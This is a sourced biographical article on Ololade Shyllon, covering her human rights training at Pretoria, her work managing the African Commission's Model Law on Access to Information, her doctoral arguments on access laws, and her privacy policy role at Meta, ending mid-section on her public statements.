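# Ololade Shyllon: from human rights law in Pretoria to privacy policy at Meta

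## Legal training and career in outline

Ololade Shyllon is a Nigerian human rights lawyer and Meta's head of privacy policy for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey. Before that she worked at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, where she managed the drafting of the Model Law on Access to Information for Africa, a template that governments can adapt for their own laws on the public's right to see official information. She also earned her master's degree and doctorate at Pretoria. The Africa CEO Forum's speaker biography, *Dr. Ololade Shyllon*, also credits her with research, training and advocacy across Africa and the Middle East.

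Most of Shyllon's jobs are harder to date than her degrees. The university's repository dates her master's dissertation, *The right to the return of African cultural heritage*, to 2007 and her doctoral thesis, *The contribution of legal frameworks on access to information to socio-economic progress*, to 2016. A book of essays she edited, *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa and other regional instruments*, came out in 2018. The Centre for Human Rights' undated *HRDA Alumni News*, named after her master's programme in Human Rights and Democratisation in Africa, gives her post at Pretoria but not when she held it. The 2024 programme of the West Africa Internet Governance Forum (WAIGF) confirms her title at Meta that year. Every other date after 2018 comes from Humantic AI's *Ololade Shyllon*, a software-generated profile for sales teams, and should count as undocumented.

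| Date | Degree, post or publication | How well documented |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Master's dissertation, University of Pretoria | Documented: Shyllon |
| No dates; overlapped with doctoral study | Programme coordinator for freedom of expression and access to information, Centre for Human Rights | Post documented, dates not: Centre for Human Rights |
| September 2016 | Doctoral thesis, University of Pretoria | Documented: Shyllon |
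| 2018 | Editor of a book on the Model Law and similar standards | Documented: Shyllon |
| April to November 2019 | Independent consultant | Undocumented: Humantic AI |
| December 2019 | Joined Meta as privacy policy lead for the region | Undocumented: Humantic AI |
| March 2022 | Became head of privacy policy for the region | Start date undocumented: Humantic AI |
| 2024 | In post as head of privacy policy | Documented: WAIGF |
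| March 2025 | Became director of privacy policy for the region | Undocumented: Humantic AI |

### The rights and the institutions

According to the Africa CEO Forum biography, Shyllon has expertise in three rights related to information: freedom of expression, access to information and privacy. Freedom of expression is the right to hold and share opinions. Access to information is the right to obtain information held by public bodies and, under some laws, private ones. Privacy protects a person's private life, which now includes a say in how governments and companies use personal data.

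The right of access to information grew out of freedom of expression, and lawyers disagree about whether it is a separate right. Salau (2017), in *The right of access to information and national security*, treats it as part of freedom of expression, while Shyllon wrote in her thesis abstract that international law had come to recognise it as a separate right. Privacy supports both rights, since people speak and ask questions more freely when nobody is watching them. It can also limit them, as when a public record that one person asks to see may contain another person's details.

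In Africa the starting point for all three is the 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. Article 9 protects the right to receive information and the right to express opinions. The Charter has no article on privacy, but the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the treaty, has filled the gap by interpretation. AfricLaw's *International Privacy Day 2026* (2026) describes the Commission as consistently reading protection for private life, dignity and personal autonomy into the text. The Commission sits in The Gambia, and one of its members serves as Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression and access to information.

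Much of the Commission's work on these rights takes the form of soft law, meaning standards such as model laws, guidelines and declarations that guide states without binding them. ACTION Namibia's *Laws & Declarations* describes a model law as a detailed set of provisions that helps lawmakers turn treaty obligations into national legislation, and that each state may adjust to its own legal system. Unlike a treaty, which binds every state that ratifies it, a model law leaves parliaments free to adopt all, part or none of it.

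The Centre for Human Rights, where Shyllon studied and then worked, is both an academic department in Pretoria's Faculty of Law and a non-governmental organisation. It opened in 1986 as part of the opposition to apartheid inside South Africa, according to its *HRDA Alumni Diaries (2000–2024)* (2025). UNESCO gave it a prize for human rights education in 2006, particularly recognising a student moot court competition and the master's programme that Shyllon was about to join.

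### The master's programme and the class of 2007

Christof Heyns, director of the Centre for Human Rights from 1999 to 2006, drafted the proposal for the programme in the late 1990s on a flight home from France. He had been reading a brochure about a human rights programme in Venice that several European universities taught together, and he wanted an African equivalent. The first students arrived in January 2000. Pretoria's first partners were Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and the University of the Western Cape in South Africa. The programme admitted about 30 people a year from across the continent, and the Centre counts 663 graduates up to 2024. Selectors looked for a strong academic record and relevant experience, and aimed for a spread of nationalities and equal numbers of men and women.

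Shyllon almost certainly arrived with a law degree, because the Centre did not introduce a version of its degree for non-lawyers until 2013. The public record does not show where she took that first degree, whether she was admitted to practise, or what she did in the years just after 2007.

The programme lasts a year, half of it in Pretoria and half at a partner university. The Centre for Human Rights published this description in 2025, so individual modules may have differed in Shyllon's time, but a 2009 graduate recalls the same split.

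Students spend the first semester in Pretoria and attend lectures every day. The modules cover research methods, democratisation and globalisation, international and comparative human rights, human rights in Africa, South Africa's legal system and Bill of Rights, and human rights in the field. Much of the work is practical. Students attend a hearing at South Africa's Constitutional Court and then write their own judgment in the case. In the human rights clinics, they work on a practical question and must produce measurable results. They also take part in set team debates and go on trips. In March 2007, students went to Rwanda, where they met the vice-president of the national human rights commission and visited the site of a mass grave. Before the semester ends, each student must defend a dissertation proposal to a panel of academics and other experts.

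In the second semester, each student must go to a partner university outside their home region of Africa, so a Nigerian cannot spend these months in West Africa. Students attend lectures or seminars, take language classes and work for at least 150 hours at a human rights institution. They also write a 20,000-word dissertation, which an academic at the host university supervises.

Shyllon very probably spent her second semester in Addis Ababa, since her supervisor, Andreas Eshete, was in the law faculty at Addis Ababa University in Ethiopia. Addis Ababa also fits the rule about regions. However, the Centre for Human Rights dates Addis Ababa's partnership in the programme from 2016, nine years too late. The two universities may have had a looser arrangement before then, or the list may omit an earlier period of partnership. Either seems likelier than a student writing in one country under a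 supervisor based in another, which would go against the programme's design.

Shyllon's dissertation was about African cultural objects in Western museums and private collections, not information rights. She examined how the objects got there, how far African states had succeeded in getting them back, and where international law on the subject fell short. Her case studies were Nigeria, her own country, and Ethiopia, which seems to have been her host country. Both have famous claims for the return of looted objects. British troops took the Maqdala treasures from the fortress of the Ethiopian emperor Tewodros II in 1868, and the Benin Bronzes, a large body of metal plaques and sculptures, from the royal palace in Benin City in 1897.

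Its central legal question was whether the return of such objects is properly a human rights matter, and whether calling it one would improve the chances of return. This matters in practice because the main treaty on illicit trade in cultural property, a 1970 UNESCO convention, does not apply retroactively, so it gives a state no claim to things that a colonial army took in the nineteenth century. Human rights law offers other arguments and other bodies that can hear them, and Shyllon also looked at how claimants might use existing human rights mechanisms.

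The Centre for Human Rights lists 27 people in the class of 2007, four of them Nigerian. Its members went on to work as magistrates, lecturers, corporate lawyers and United Nations staff. One, Horace Adjolohoun of Benin, became a senior legal expert at the African Commission, for which Shyllon later helped draft standards. Five members of the class, including Adjolohoun and Shyllon, later completed doctorates at Pretoria.

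### The doctorate and the work at the Centre

Shyllon's doctorate is an LLD, a research doctorate in law, in the field of human rights. Her supervisor was Frans Viljoen, the master's programme's first academic coordinator, who directed the Centre from 2007 to 2023, throughout her time as a student there. The thesis, dated September 2016, examines what access to information laws in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda contribute to social and economic progress. The repository entry also gives an unlabelled date of April 2017, which may be that of the graduation ceremony. The university added the thesis to its online repository only in December 2025, although her master's dissertation was there by June 2008.

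While working on her doctorate, Shyllon was also programme coordinator for freedom of expression and access to information at the Centre for Human Rights, according to its alumni listing. Her entry describes her as both "Dr" and a doctoral candidate, probably because someone updated the title and left the rest alone. At least part of the page was written by about 2013, since it gives a classmate's current employer as Kenya's Truth, Justice and Reconciliation Commission, which delivered its final report that year. If Shyllon's entry is of the same age, she was coordinator around the time that the African Commission launched the Model Law, in April 2013 according to the Centre's *Official launch of the Model Law on Access to Information in Africa* (2013).

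It is unclear how long she stayed at the Centre. The 2018 book came out of a conference that the Centre organised, which shows a continuing connection, though she may no longer have been employed there. Humantic AI lists her as an independent consultant by April 2019 and at Meta from December 2019.

The Africa CEO Forum biography is also undated, but it gives her employer as "Meta (Facebook)" and mentions the metaverse, the virtual worlds that the company made its stated purpose when it changed its name in October 2021. Shyllon was therefore head of privacy policy at some point after that change. This is consistent with the March 2022 promotion in the Humantic AI profile, but equally consistent with a date some months earlier or later.

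## Drafting African standards on access to information

The Model Law grew out of the African Commission's decision in November 2007 to add access to information to the duties of its Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression. Commissioner Pansy Tlakula, a South African lawyer, took on the combined role. In November 2010 the Commission passed Resolution 167, instructing Tlakula to lead the drafting of model legislation. The Open Society Foundations, the project's main funder, wrote in *The Right to Information in Africa* (2012) that many people doubted the project would produce anything.

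Tlakula wrote in her preface to the published text, the African Commission's *Model Law on Access to Information for Africa* (2013), that only 11 of the African Union's 54 members had an access to information law. She added that states had relied on legislation from elsewhere, so many laws and bills took too little account of poor record keeping and secrecy in the public service, or of citizens who could not read, had little money or could not easily get to a court.

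### How the Model Law was made

Tlakula asked the Centre for Human Rights to lead the technical drafting of the law. The Open Society Justice Initiative, the foundations' legal programme, helped organise consultations and civil society support. After a first meeting of experts in Pretoria, a working group prepared a draft in time for the Commission's session in Banjul in April 2011, five months after the resolution.

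Between June 2011 and June 2012, the organisers held regional consultations in Mozambique, Kenya, Senegal and Tunisia. The Nairobi meeting, in August 2011, brought together government and civil society leaders from seven countries, according to the Africa Freedom of Information Centre, which helped to organise it. Drafts also went online for public comment. The Commission reviewed the text, which then had 107 sections, in October 2012 in Yamoussoukro, Côte d'Ivoire, and sent it back with suggestions. The version it adopted in February 2013 and launched in Banjul on 12 April has 88 sections. It was the Commission's first model law, although other African Union bodies had produced some before.

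Shyllon managed the project at the Centre for Human Rights, later with help from Ahmed Sayaad, and was a member of the working group. In a launch speech published by the Centre, its director, Viljoen, singled out her "crucial contribution". He was her doctoral supervisor and so not a neutral judge, but the Commission's own acknowledgements confirm that she was in the working group. Viljoen gave his main thanks to Tlakula, saying there would have been no law to launch without her energy and resolve.

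The other working group members on both lists are Chibuzor Ekwekwuo, Anta Guissé, Maxwell Kadiri, Sampa Kangwa-Wilkie, Chantal Kisoon, Henry Maina, Irene Mbengue-Eleke and Tammy O'Connor. With Shyllon that makes nine, though Tlakula gives the number as ten in her preface. Viljoen said a smaller drafting group did the writing, but he did not name its members. Shyllon may well have been one of them, given her job, but no source connects her with particular clauses.

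### What the Model Law requires

Any person or organisation may ask for information, whatever their nationality. Public bodies must answer requests for anything they hold, unless an exemption applies. This duty covers every branch of government and any body that the constitution or a statute creates. It also covers what the Model Law calls relevant private bodies, such as a company that runs a public service or a charity with state funding, but only for the publicly funded or public part of their work. Other private bodies, including ordinary businesses, must answer only if the information may help someone to exercise or protect a right.

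Public bodies and relevant private bodies must also publish a lot of information without waiting for a request. They have 30 days to publish new contracts, licences, environmental impact assessments and details of subsidies, including the recipients. Every year they must publish their budgets, pay bands, and staff travel expenses and gifts. If a body fails to publish one of its rules on time, it may not penalise someone who did not know of the rule and could lawfully have avoided the penalty had they known.

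An office may withhold information only on grounds in the law's own list. These protect:

- other people's personal information
- trade secrets and other commercial interests
- a person's life, health or safety
- defence and national security
- international relations
- the state's management of the economy
- law enforcement
- confidences between doctor and patient, lawyer and client, or journalist and source
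- examinations and recruitment that are still under way.

An official can also refuse a manifestly vexatious request, but must sign an affidavit explaining why. A "secret" stamp alone does not justify withholding a document. Even when information falls under an exemption, the office must apply a public interest test and may refuse only if the harm from release demonstrably outweighs the public interest in it.

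### A request that involves someone else's privacy

Suppose a district agriculture office uses public money to give irrigation pumps to poor farmers. A farmer suspects that a wealthy trader got one by understating his income. The office should already have published the trader's name under the rule on subsidies. The farmer wants the trader's whole application file, which includes his income, land holdings, bank details and a medical certificate.

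She can go to the office and ask. The information officer must write down her request, give her a copy and acknowledge it straight away. She need not give a reason or pay to ask. The office may charge for copies, but not if she is poor or the information is in the public interest. It has 21 days to decide, and may extend this once by up to 14 days if it needs to consult people or search through a lot of material. A new national law would allow 45 days in its first year and 35 in its second. If somebody's life or liberty depended on the file, the limit would be 48 hours. If the office misses its deadline, the request counts as refused and the farmer can appeal.

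Because the file concerns someone else, the officer must take reasonable steps to tell the trader within eight days. The trader then has ten days to consent or object. If he does not reply, the officer must assume that he does not object, and can no longer refuse access on privacy grounds.

If the trader objects, the officer can still release the file, but must first consider whether this would be an "unreasonable disclosure" of personal information. An office cannot use this exemption for facts that are already public, or for facts about an official's position or functions. Neither limit helps the farmer much, since the trader is not an official and most of the file is private. The officer would probably find that the exemption covers at least the trader's bank and medical details.

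The officer then applies the public interest test. The public has a strong interest in knowing whether the trader qualified for the pump. His declared income is directly relevant to that, but his account number and medical history probably aren't. The officer would likely release the file with those details blacked out and tell the farmer how much is missing. The test leaves room for judgement, though, and another officer might hide the land holdings too.

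Released information enters the public domain, so the officer cannot give the farmer the file on condition that she keeps it to herself. The officer therefore has to consider the harm to the trader if everyone in the district reads it.

The farmer does not get the file yet. The trader has ten days to ask for an internal review, which the head of the office must decide personally within 15 days. The trader can then apply to the information commissioners, who make up the independent oversight body each country would set up. Even without an extension, about seven weeks could pass before the dispute reaches them. The office must withhold the file until the trader's right to apply expires, but the Model Law sets no deadline for applying to the commissioners, so a country adopting the law would need to set one.

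If the office refuses the request instead, the farmer has 60 days to ask for an internal review, and can then go to the commissioners. The office must prove that an exemption applies and that the harm outweighs the public interest. The commissioners can read the disputed file, issue binding orders and impose fines, and a court can review their decision. Anyone who destroys or falsifies the file to keep it from her commits a crime. To protect the commissioners from political pressure, the Model Law bars anyone who has held political office in the previous five years from becoming a commissioner, and requires a two-thirds vote in parliament to dismiss one early.

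The farmer would find it harder to get the file if it belonged to a private bank with no public role. She would have to explain how it might help her exercise or protect a right, and prove this if the bank disagreed.

### Criticism of the 2011 draft

In August 2011 the Centre for Law and Democracy, a Canadian organisation that promotes the right to information, and the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a human rights group, sent the Commission 20 pages of criticism. Their *Comments on the Draft Model Law for AU Member States* (2011) praised the draft for its strong protection of the right to information. But the two organisations thought that it sometimes favoured access too heavily over other rights and interests, and they doubted that officials could follow some of its procedures.

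The two groups had their clearest success with the public interest test. The draft required an office to release exempt information if the public interest outweighed the harm. The groups wanted the office to release it unless the harm outweighed the public interest. The final text requires release even when the two are evenly balanced, which the draft did not. The groups also objected to an exemption for an office's "deliberative processes", because officials could stretch it to cover much of their work. They asked for a narrower version, and the final text has no such exemption.

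The idea of including private companies came from South Africa, where a person can obtain a company's information if it is "required" to exercise or protect a right. Under the draft, it was enough that the information "may assist". The Centre for Law and Democracy and the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights thought this standard was too low, and suggested covering information that "could reasonably be expected to be required". They also worried about the cost to businesses of audits, compulsory information manuals and free copies for poor people. The final text keeps "may assist" and all three requirements, but lets companies charge for transcription.

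The critics also argued that the oversight body should have only precisely defined powers, because no body is fully safe from political influence. They added that contempt orders normally belong to courts. The final text still lets the body make contempt orders and any other order that the commissioners consider "just and equitable".

The outcome of the groups' other requests was mixed:

| Request in 2011 | Final text of 2013 |
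|---|---|
| Merge the near-identical rules for public and private bodies | Done |
| Stop offices from transferring requests for information that they hold themselves | Done |
| Make internal review compulsory before an appeal to the commissioners | Done, with exceptions such as urgent requests |
| Keep the requester's name out of notices to third parties | Done for ordinary requests, but not urgent ones |
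| Set ambitious targets for publication, with seven to ten years to meet them | Long list of information to publish, but no such phasing |
| Tighten the ten-year limit on most official secrecy | No general time limit at all |
| Change the 48-hour limit to two working days | Not done |
| Let other senior staff decide internal reviews | Not done |
| Open commissioners' posts to people who are not human rights advocates | Not done |

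Other people commented too, so these two groups may not have caused every change they asked for. Still, the drafters mostly accepted suggestions that helped requesters or simplified the text, and rejected those that would have helped officials and companies. The loss of the ten-year limit is an exception. The drafters' approach gave countries a high standard to aim for, but it did little to address the worry that weak administrations could not meet it.

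### Election guidelines and digital rights

Shyllon also worked on the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' *Guidelines on Access to Information and Elections in Africa*, which the Commission adopted on 10 November 2017. The acknowledgements name her as one of 12 members of the working group. Maxwell Kadiri and Henry Maina had also worked on the Model Law. Tlakula began the Guidelines project after a Commission resolution in August 2015, and her successor as Special Rapporteur, Lawrence Mute, completed it.

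The process resembled that of the Model Law but included only two regional consultations. The first took place in Maputo in March 2017, according to the Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria's *Southern Africa Consultation on the Draft Guidelines on Access to Information* (2017), and the second in Nairobi that June. The Centre's Freedom of Expression and Access to Information Unit acted as secretariat, according to its *Call for Comments* (2017). No source shows that Shyllon managed this project, although she had managed the Model Law project.

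The guidelines focus on what organisations should publish without a request. Election authorities should release results for each polling station, and parties should disclose their campaign funding and spending. Regulators should not shut down the internet during elections, and must give reasons if they do. Media organisations, including online ones, should publish plans for an open archive of political advertisements, covering those aimed at particular individuals or groups.

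The guidelines are less cautious about privacy than the Model Law. They call on election authorities to publish a voters' roll with each person's full name, identity number, age, gender and, where available, photograph. This helps parties and observers spot false entries, but it exposes millions of people to identity theft or intimidation. The guidelines contain a general exemption for unreasonable disclosure of personal information but do not explain how it applies to the roll.

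There is no comparable evidence that Shyllon worked on the Commission's *Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information* (2019), which replaced a 2002 declaration and added principles on internet access, surveillance and personal data. Its introduction does not name the team of 15 people who led the drafting. The Centre for Human Rights named Hlengiwe Dube as its unit's representative in the process and did not mention Shyllon. By then the unit had "digital rights" in its title. A later notice from the Centre lists Dube as coordinator of its digital rights work and does not mention Shyllon either.

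Shyllon's Africa CEO Forum biography says she "led and participated in" the development of standards for the African Union, but does not name them. Other sources confirm her work on two, the Model Law and the election guidelines. Nothing links her to the Commission's more recent work in this field, such as the three resolutions on online platforms, data rights and the integrity of information reported in Development Diaries' *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions* (2026).

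## What Shyllon argued about access to information laws

Shyllon begins her doctoral thesis with the paradox that most African states have enough minerals and farmland to give their people a dignified life, yet many Africans lack the basics. In her abstract, she blames corruption, bad governance and a lack of transparency and accountability. She concludes that laws on access to information can improve social and economic conditions, provided people put the information to good use.

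She used Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda as qualitative case studies. South Africa passed its access law in 2000, Uganda in 2005 and Nigeria in 2011. Their constitutions also differ. *The State of Access to Information in Africa* (2025), a ten-country comparison by AFEX, a network of free expression groups, lists South Africa and Uganda, but not Nigeria, among those with a constitutional right to information.

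### Three layers of law

Shyllon compares constitutional provisions, dedicated access laws, and laws with another main purpose that also require officials to disclose information. She concludes that a constitutional right and a dedicated law work best together.

A constitutional right to information and a dedicated law make up for each other's gaps. A constitutional right binds parliament as well as officials, and a court can use it against an old secrecy law. But constitutions rarely specify whom to ask, how long an office has to reply or where to appeal. Ghana's constitution has guaranteed the right since 1992, but the country had no dedicated law until 2019. Nigeria has a dedicated law but no explicit constitutional right. Its Freedom of Information Act includes a clause giving it priority over conflicting laws, yet AFEX found that agencies still exploit the Official Secrets Act. An explicit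 constitutional right would give Nigerian judges a firmer basis for stopping them.

South Africa has both layers, but its constitution covers "any information", while its Promotion of Access to Information Act covers only records. One person AFEX interviewed requested information for a story and waited about a month before learning that it was not a "record".

Shyllon's third layer includes rules on public procurement, environmental impact assessment and corruption. Procurement rules may require a public office to publish its tenders and contract awards, and environmental rules may require a mining company to release its impact assessment before it starts digging. People living near the mine could then see the assessment even in a country with no access law. But each rule covers only the documents in its own field, so the same people could not use the environmental rules to find out what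 had happened to their school's budget.

She recommended these rules as an alternative because most African states in 2016 had neither a constitutional right nor a dedicated law. Just over half now have a dedicated law. She wanted states to adopt and enforce all three layers, and did not see the third as only a stopgap.

### Requests in South Africa, Uganda and Nigeria

In the abstract, Shyllon promises empirical evidence from the three countries but describes no individual requests. Examples from other sources show what these laws can achieve and how hard they can be to use.

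The South African example comes from Viljoen's speech at the launch of the Model Law, which the Centre for Human Rights published. The country's access law had forced a state-owned company to reveal a secret deal with a mining company that affected electricity prices. Viljoen used the case to connect access to information with social and economic rights, since people who pay for electricity can hardly challenge a deal they know nothing about.

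Two Ugandans got information from public bodies only by going beyond the ordinary procedure. One asked a government body for figures that the requester called "not even that contentious". The Access to Information Act gives officials 21 days to answer such requests, but the body refused. The requester then published their own figures, which were obviously wrong, and the body had to release the correct ones. The other Ugandan told AFEX they had to threaten a public body with a lawsuit before it would hand over information.

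In Nigeria's most important recent case, the Supreme Court confirmed in April 2025 that the Freedom of Information Act applies in all 36 states, so state agencies can no longer argue that it binds only federal bodies. The ruling may not speed up replies much. The Act allows seven days for a reply, but many requests go unanswered for months or years, and a person whose request fails must go straight to court because the Act provides no administrative appeal.

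### What the case studies can prove

A good case study can trace how information leads to change. For example, someone obtains a document, learns from it that the government has not done what it should, and uses it to pressure officials or win in court. Salau similarly describes people using information to compel a government to meet its obligations on social and economic rights. If officials gave way only after the document came out, that is decent evidence that the document made a difference.

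Case studies are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. A researcher can easily find the request that exposed a secret contract, but not the hundreds that people gave up on. A few successes also can't show what would have happened without the law, since a journalist might have got the same contract from a leak.

Comparing whole countries does not solve the problem. In a master's thesis, Abdulai argues that South Africa, which has a strong access law, has a stronger democracy, a better human rights record and more development than Uganda, which has a weak one. But South Africa was much richer than Uganda long before either passed its law, and a government that respects rights may be more willing to pass a strong law. AFEX's own figures show the opposite pattern. Botswana, the only one of its ten countries without an access law, ranks 51st out of 140 for the rule of law, ahead of the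 other nine. Uganda, which has one of the oldest access laws in the group, ranks last, at 129th.

Shyllon's claim is more careful than Abdulai's. She writes of the "enabling role" of access to information, and says it brings social and economic progress only through "strategic use". A list of unfinished clinics, for example, can help get them built only if somebody takes it to a newspaper, a member of parliament or a judge. She therefore calls on civil society groups to do more advocacy, litigation and training, and to work together.

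South African research supports her on this point. *Democracy and access to information in South Africa* (2021), a doctoral thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, follows two non-governmental groups that requested information under the country's law. Both disputes ended only in court, which suggests that a group needs money and lawyers as well as a legal right. In *The Role of the Right to Information in the Contestation of Power*, Adeleke partly blames misconceptions about the state, the public and the access law.

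Shyllon's argument is also hard to disprove because it depends on people using information strategically. If people obtain information and nothing improves, a defender can always say they did not use it strategically. A fair test would have to define strategic use in advance and then compare similar districts with and without it.

### The 2018 book

Shyllon's thesis is mainly about what access laws achieve. The book she edited two years later examines whether African soft law leads states to pass such laws and comply with them. The Norwegian government helped to fund the conference that led to the book. According to the book's description, the Model Law "significantly influenced" access to information in Africa.

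Shyllon wrote the introduction and a chapter on the opportunities and challenges in implementing the constitutional right. In *Right to Access Legal Information in Africa*, Nyehita (2023) cites that chapter to support the claim that most African constitutions adopted after 2010 treat access to information as separate from freedom of expression, giving Angola, Kenya, Morocco, Zimbabwe and Egypt as examples. A separate right simplifies lawsuits because applicants don't first have to persuade the judge that freedom of expression includes a right to see government files.

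Other contributors studied Ghana, Kenya, Sudan and Zimbabwe, or soft law on subjects such as displaced people and reproductive health. In *Implementing a Model Access to Information Law in Africa*, Belalba Barreto and Sears (2018) looked for lessons in the Americas, where the Organization of American States had published a model law in 2010 with a guide to help governments implement it. They credited that law and the work of civil society with influencing states in the region, and suggested litigation and advocacy strategies that might also work in Africa.

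### Kenya and Ghana

Anne Nderi's chapter covers the Model Law's impact in Kenya, which offers some of the best evidence that soft law can shape national law. Lawrence Mute, the former Special Rapporteur, wrote in a 2024 newsletter edited by Dube that Kenya's 2016 Act largely conforms to the Model Law. RTI Rating's *Kenya* (2016), part of an international rating of access laws, praises the Act's near-perfect scope and its strong, independent oversight body. But it notes that officials need not give people a receipt for their requests or waive fees for the poor. The Model Law protects requesters on both points.

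Kenya was already working towards an access law, however. Its 2010 constitution guaranteed the right, and in early 2012 the government promised to pass a law by that November, according to the Centre for Law and Democracy (2014). A ministry had a well-regarded draft by then, a year before the African Commission adopted the Model Law. Kenyan drafters may have borrowed from early versions of the Model Law, but similar wording does not prove it. Kenya's Act and the Model Law both give officials 21 days to reply, but so does Uganda's Act, which is eight years older than the Model Law. The bill that finally passed in Kenya came from an individual member of parliament, Priscilla Nyokabi, according to The Standard's *Law on access to information was long overdue*.

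Ugonna Ukaigwe's chapter is about Ghana. Campaigners there relied heavily on a draft of the Model Law when they proposed changes to a government bill, according to the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative's *A historical background of Ghana's struggle to enact the Right to Information*. The parliamentary committee promised amendments but made none, and the bill lapsed after the 2012 elections.

A later bill still had many gaps. The Centre for Law and Democracy's *Ghana* (2018) gave it 89 points out of 150, enough for 49th place among 111 countries. Parliament passed a law in 2019, after almost 20 years of effort. Some members remained deeply resistant to it, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international body through which governments pledge reforms. Ghana's campaigners could take good arguments and ready-made clauses from the Model Law, but parliament did not have to use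 them.

### Zimbabwe and cosmetic compliance

Nhlanhla Ngwenya titled the chapter on Zimbabwe "Compliance through decoration". When the book came out, Zimbabwe still had its 2002 Access to Information and Protection of Privacy Act. Despite its name, people associated the Act mainly with restrictions on the media, and the press freedom group MISA called it "patently unconstitutional". Tlakula had urged Zimbabwe to adopt the Model Law on a 2016 visit, according to MISA Zimbabwe's *Zim must adopt Access to Information Model law* (2016).

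Zimbabwe replaced the old law in 2020, but Mututwa, Mututwa and Ndlovu, in *Policy change or tactical retreat?*, found that very little had changed. In Dube's newsletter, Mute gives the example of the Zimbabwe Media Commission, which hears appeals. The constitution makes the commission independent, yet it must consult the information minister before it makes regulations under the new Act, contrary to the Model Law.

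Zimbabwe is also a problem for Shyllon's thesis, because it now has both layers she preferred. Combining them may still be the best legal framework available, but it does not help much if ministers can influence the body meant to enforce it.

Nigeria shows another limit of soft law. Mute visited the country as Special Rapporteur and recommended significant changes to bring its Act into line with the Model Law. He concedes that Nigeria may not have made these changes, but says they still feature in its debates about reform.

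The Centre for Law and Democracy predicted much of this in 2011. It thought few states would adopt the Model Law as it stood, and expected the text to be more useful for raising awareness and helping people draft laws. Campaigners and researchers have also found it useful for judging laws. MISA used it to assess Zimbabwe's replacement bill, and AFEX used its principles to compare national laws.

### How many countries have access laws

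Henry Maina, who helped draft the Model Law, said in *Gambia*, an announcement of the law's adoption, that the drafting process had encouraged more countries to pass access laws or start work on them. But the Open Society Foundations reported in 2012 that six African countries had passed such laws in the previous five years and at least nine more were close to doing so. Many of the later laws might therefore have been passed anyway.

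| Year | African countries with an access law | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | Centre for Law and Democracy |
| 2013 | 11 | Tlakula |
| 2014 | 13 | Centre for Law and Democracy |
| 2016 | 21 | The Standard |
| 2024 | 29 | Mute, in Dube's newsletter |

These counts may not all have been made the same way, but they suggest the Model Law had at most a modest effect. Eight countries passed laws in the four years before its adoption and ten in the three years after. The pace then fell, and only eight more had passed laws by 2024, perhaps because the most willing governments had already acted.

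### How well the laws work

Having an access to information law is often not enough. Nyehita found that access laws had made "minimal impact" on the problems of African democracy, partly because soft law lacks strong means of enforcement. Okoli (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Implementing Access to Information Laws*, points to vague laws, excessive exemptions, weak penalties, a culture of secrecy, and a lack of money, training and technology. Some offices in Ghana charged requesters huge sums until the new information commission standardised the fees.

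AFEX reached similar conclusions in 2025. In Tanzania, appeals often end with a government minister, and officials face severe penalties for wrongly releasing information but none for wrongly withholding it. Kenya did not issue general regulations for its 2016 Act until December 2023, but its oversight body trains officials and has set up an online portal for requests. One journalist found it easier to get information in Kenya than in Uganda.

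AFEX's evidence is limited because all ten countries were once under British rule and its 13 interviewees came from only five of them. The interviewees worked for civil society groups, law firms and universities, so the study provides little evidence of how officials see the matter or how an ordinary farmer might fare.

Better figures are scarce, partly because governments do not collect them. Ugandan public bodies must report to parliament every year on the requests they receive and their responses, but AFEX found that none had done so. Without these reports, nobody can say what share of requests succeed, let alone how many lead to the social and economic progress Shyllon had in mind.

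## Privacy policy at Meta

The only date for Shyllon's arrival at Meta is December 2019, which Humantic AI gives without documentation. Her promotion to director in 2025 is better documented. *Our Speakers*, a list from the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC), gives her title as "Director of Privacy Policy, Africa, Middle East and Turkey". The list is the latest dated evidence of her in the post. The Commission drew it up for a conference of African regulators in Abuja, which ITPulse's *Nigeria's Dr. Olatunji leads Anglophone Africa in data protection push* (2025) dates to 6–8 May 2025.

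Shyllon is responsible for privacy, not for Meta's public policy as a whole. UN Global Compact's *Kojo Boakye* lists Boakye as vice president of public policy for the same region. He held that post when he took part in a forum on African data governance on 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025). On the privacy side, NDPC's *Stefano Fratta* describes Fratta as the vice president whose teams deal with regulators and other outsiders in several regions, including Shyllon's. She may well report to him, but no source sets out the chain of command.

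### What the job involves

Shyllon's biography for WAIGF says she works with policymakers, academics and civil society organisations across the region. Her Africa CEO Forum biography says she also works with people inside the company, and that the aim is to "shape and inform" Meta's approach to privacy. The job has little to do with writing Meta's privacy notice for users.

In July 2025, Meta advertised for a *Privacy Policy Manager, Sub-Saharan Africa*, a more junior post in the regional team, based in London. The notice shows what the team does rather than what Shyllon does herself. The manager would follow privacy issues affecting Meta in Africa, analyse proposed laws and advise the company on their effects. They would also draft submissions, get to know officials, academics and charities, and speak for Meta at conferences. Meta wanted at least eight years' experience in a policy role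 and preferred people who had worked at a data protection authority, another regulator or a trade association.

If a government published a bill that would make companies ask permission before sending personal data abroad, the team would work out which of Meta's services it affected, agree on a position with other departments, and present it to the ministry in writing and in meetings. If officials or campaigners had a good reason for the restriction, the team could also explain it to the people who build the services.

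The notice gives much less detail about Shyllon's work at Meta than about her earlier career. At the 2024 Internet Governance Forum, Emilar Gandhi, Meta's head of engagement, said her role was to make sure the company talks to outsiders whenever it builds products or writes policies, according to IGF's *Her Data,Her Policies* (2024). Shyllon's biographies suggest a similar role, but they give no example of a product or policy that changed because of her advice.

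### Shyllon's public statements

The only substantial account of what Shyllon has said for Meta is The Guardian Nigeria's undated report on a telecoms forum in Lagos, *Nigeria tasked on Africa's $300b digital economy gains*. The forum probably took place between June and October 2023, because the article quotes the head of the Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which was created that June, and names Umar Danbatta as head of the telecoms regulator, a job he left that October.

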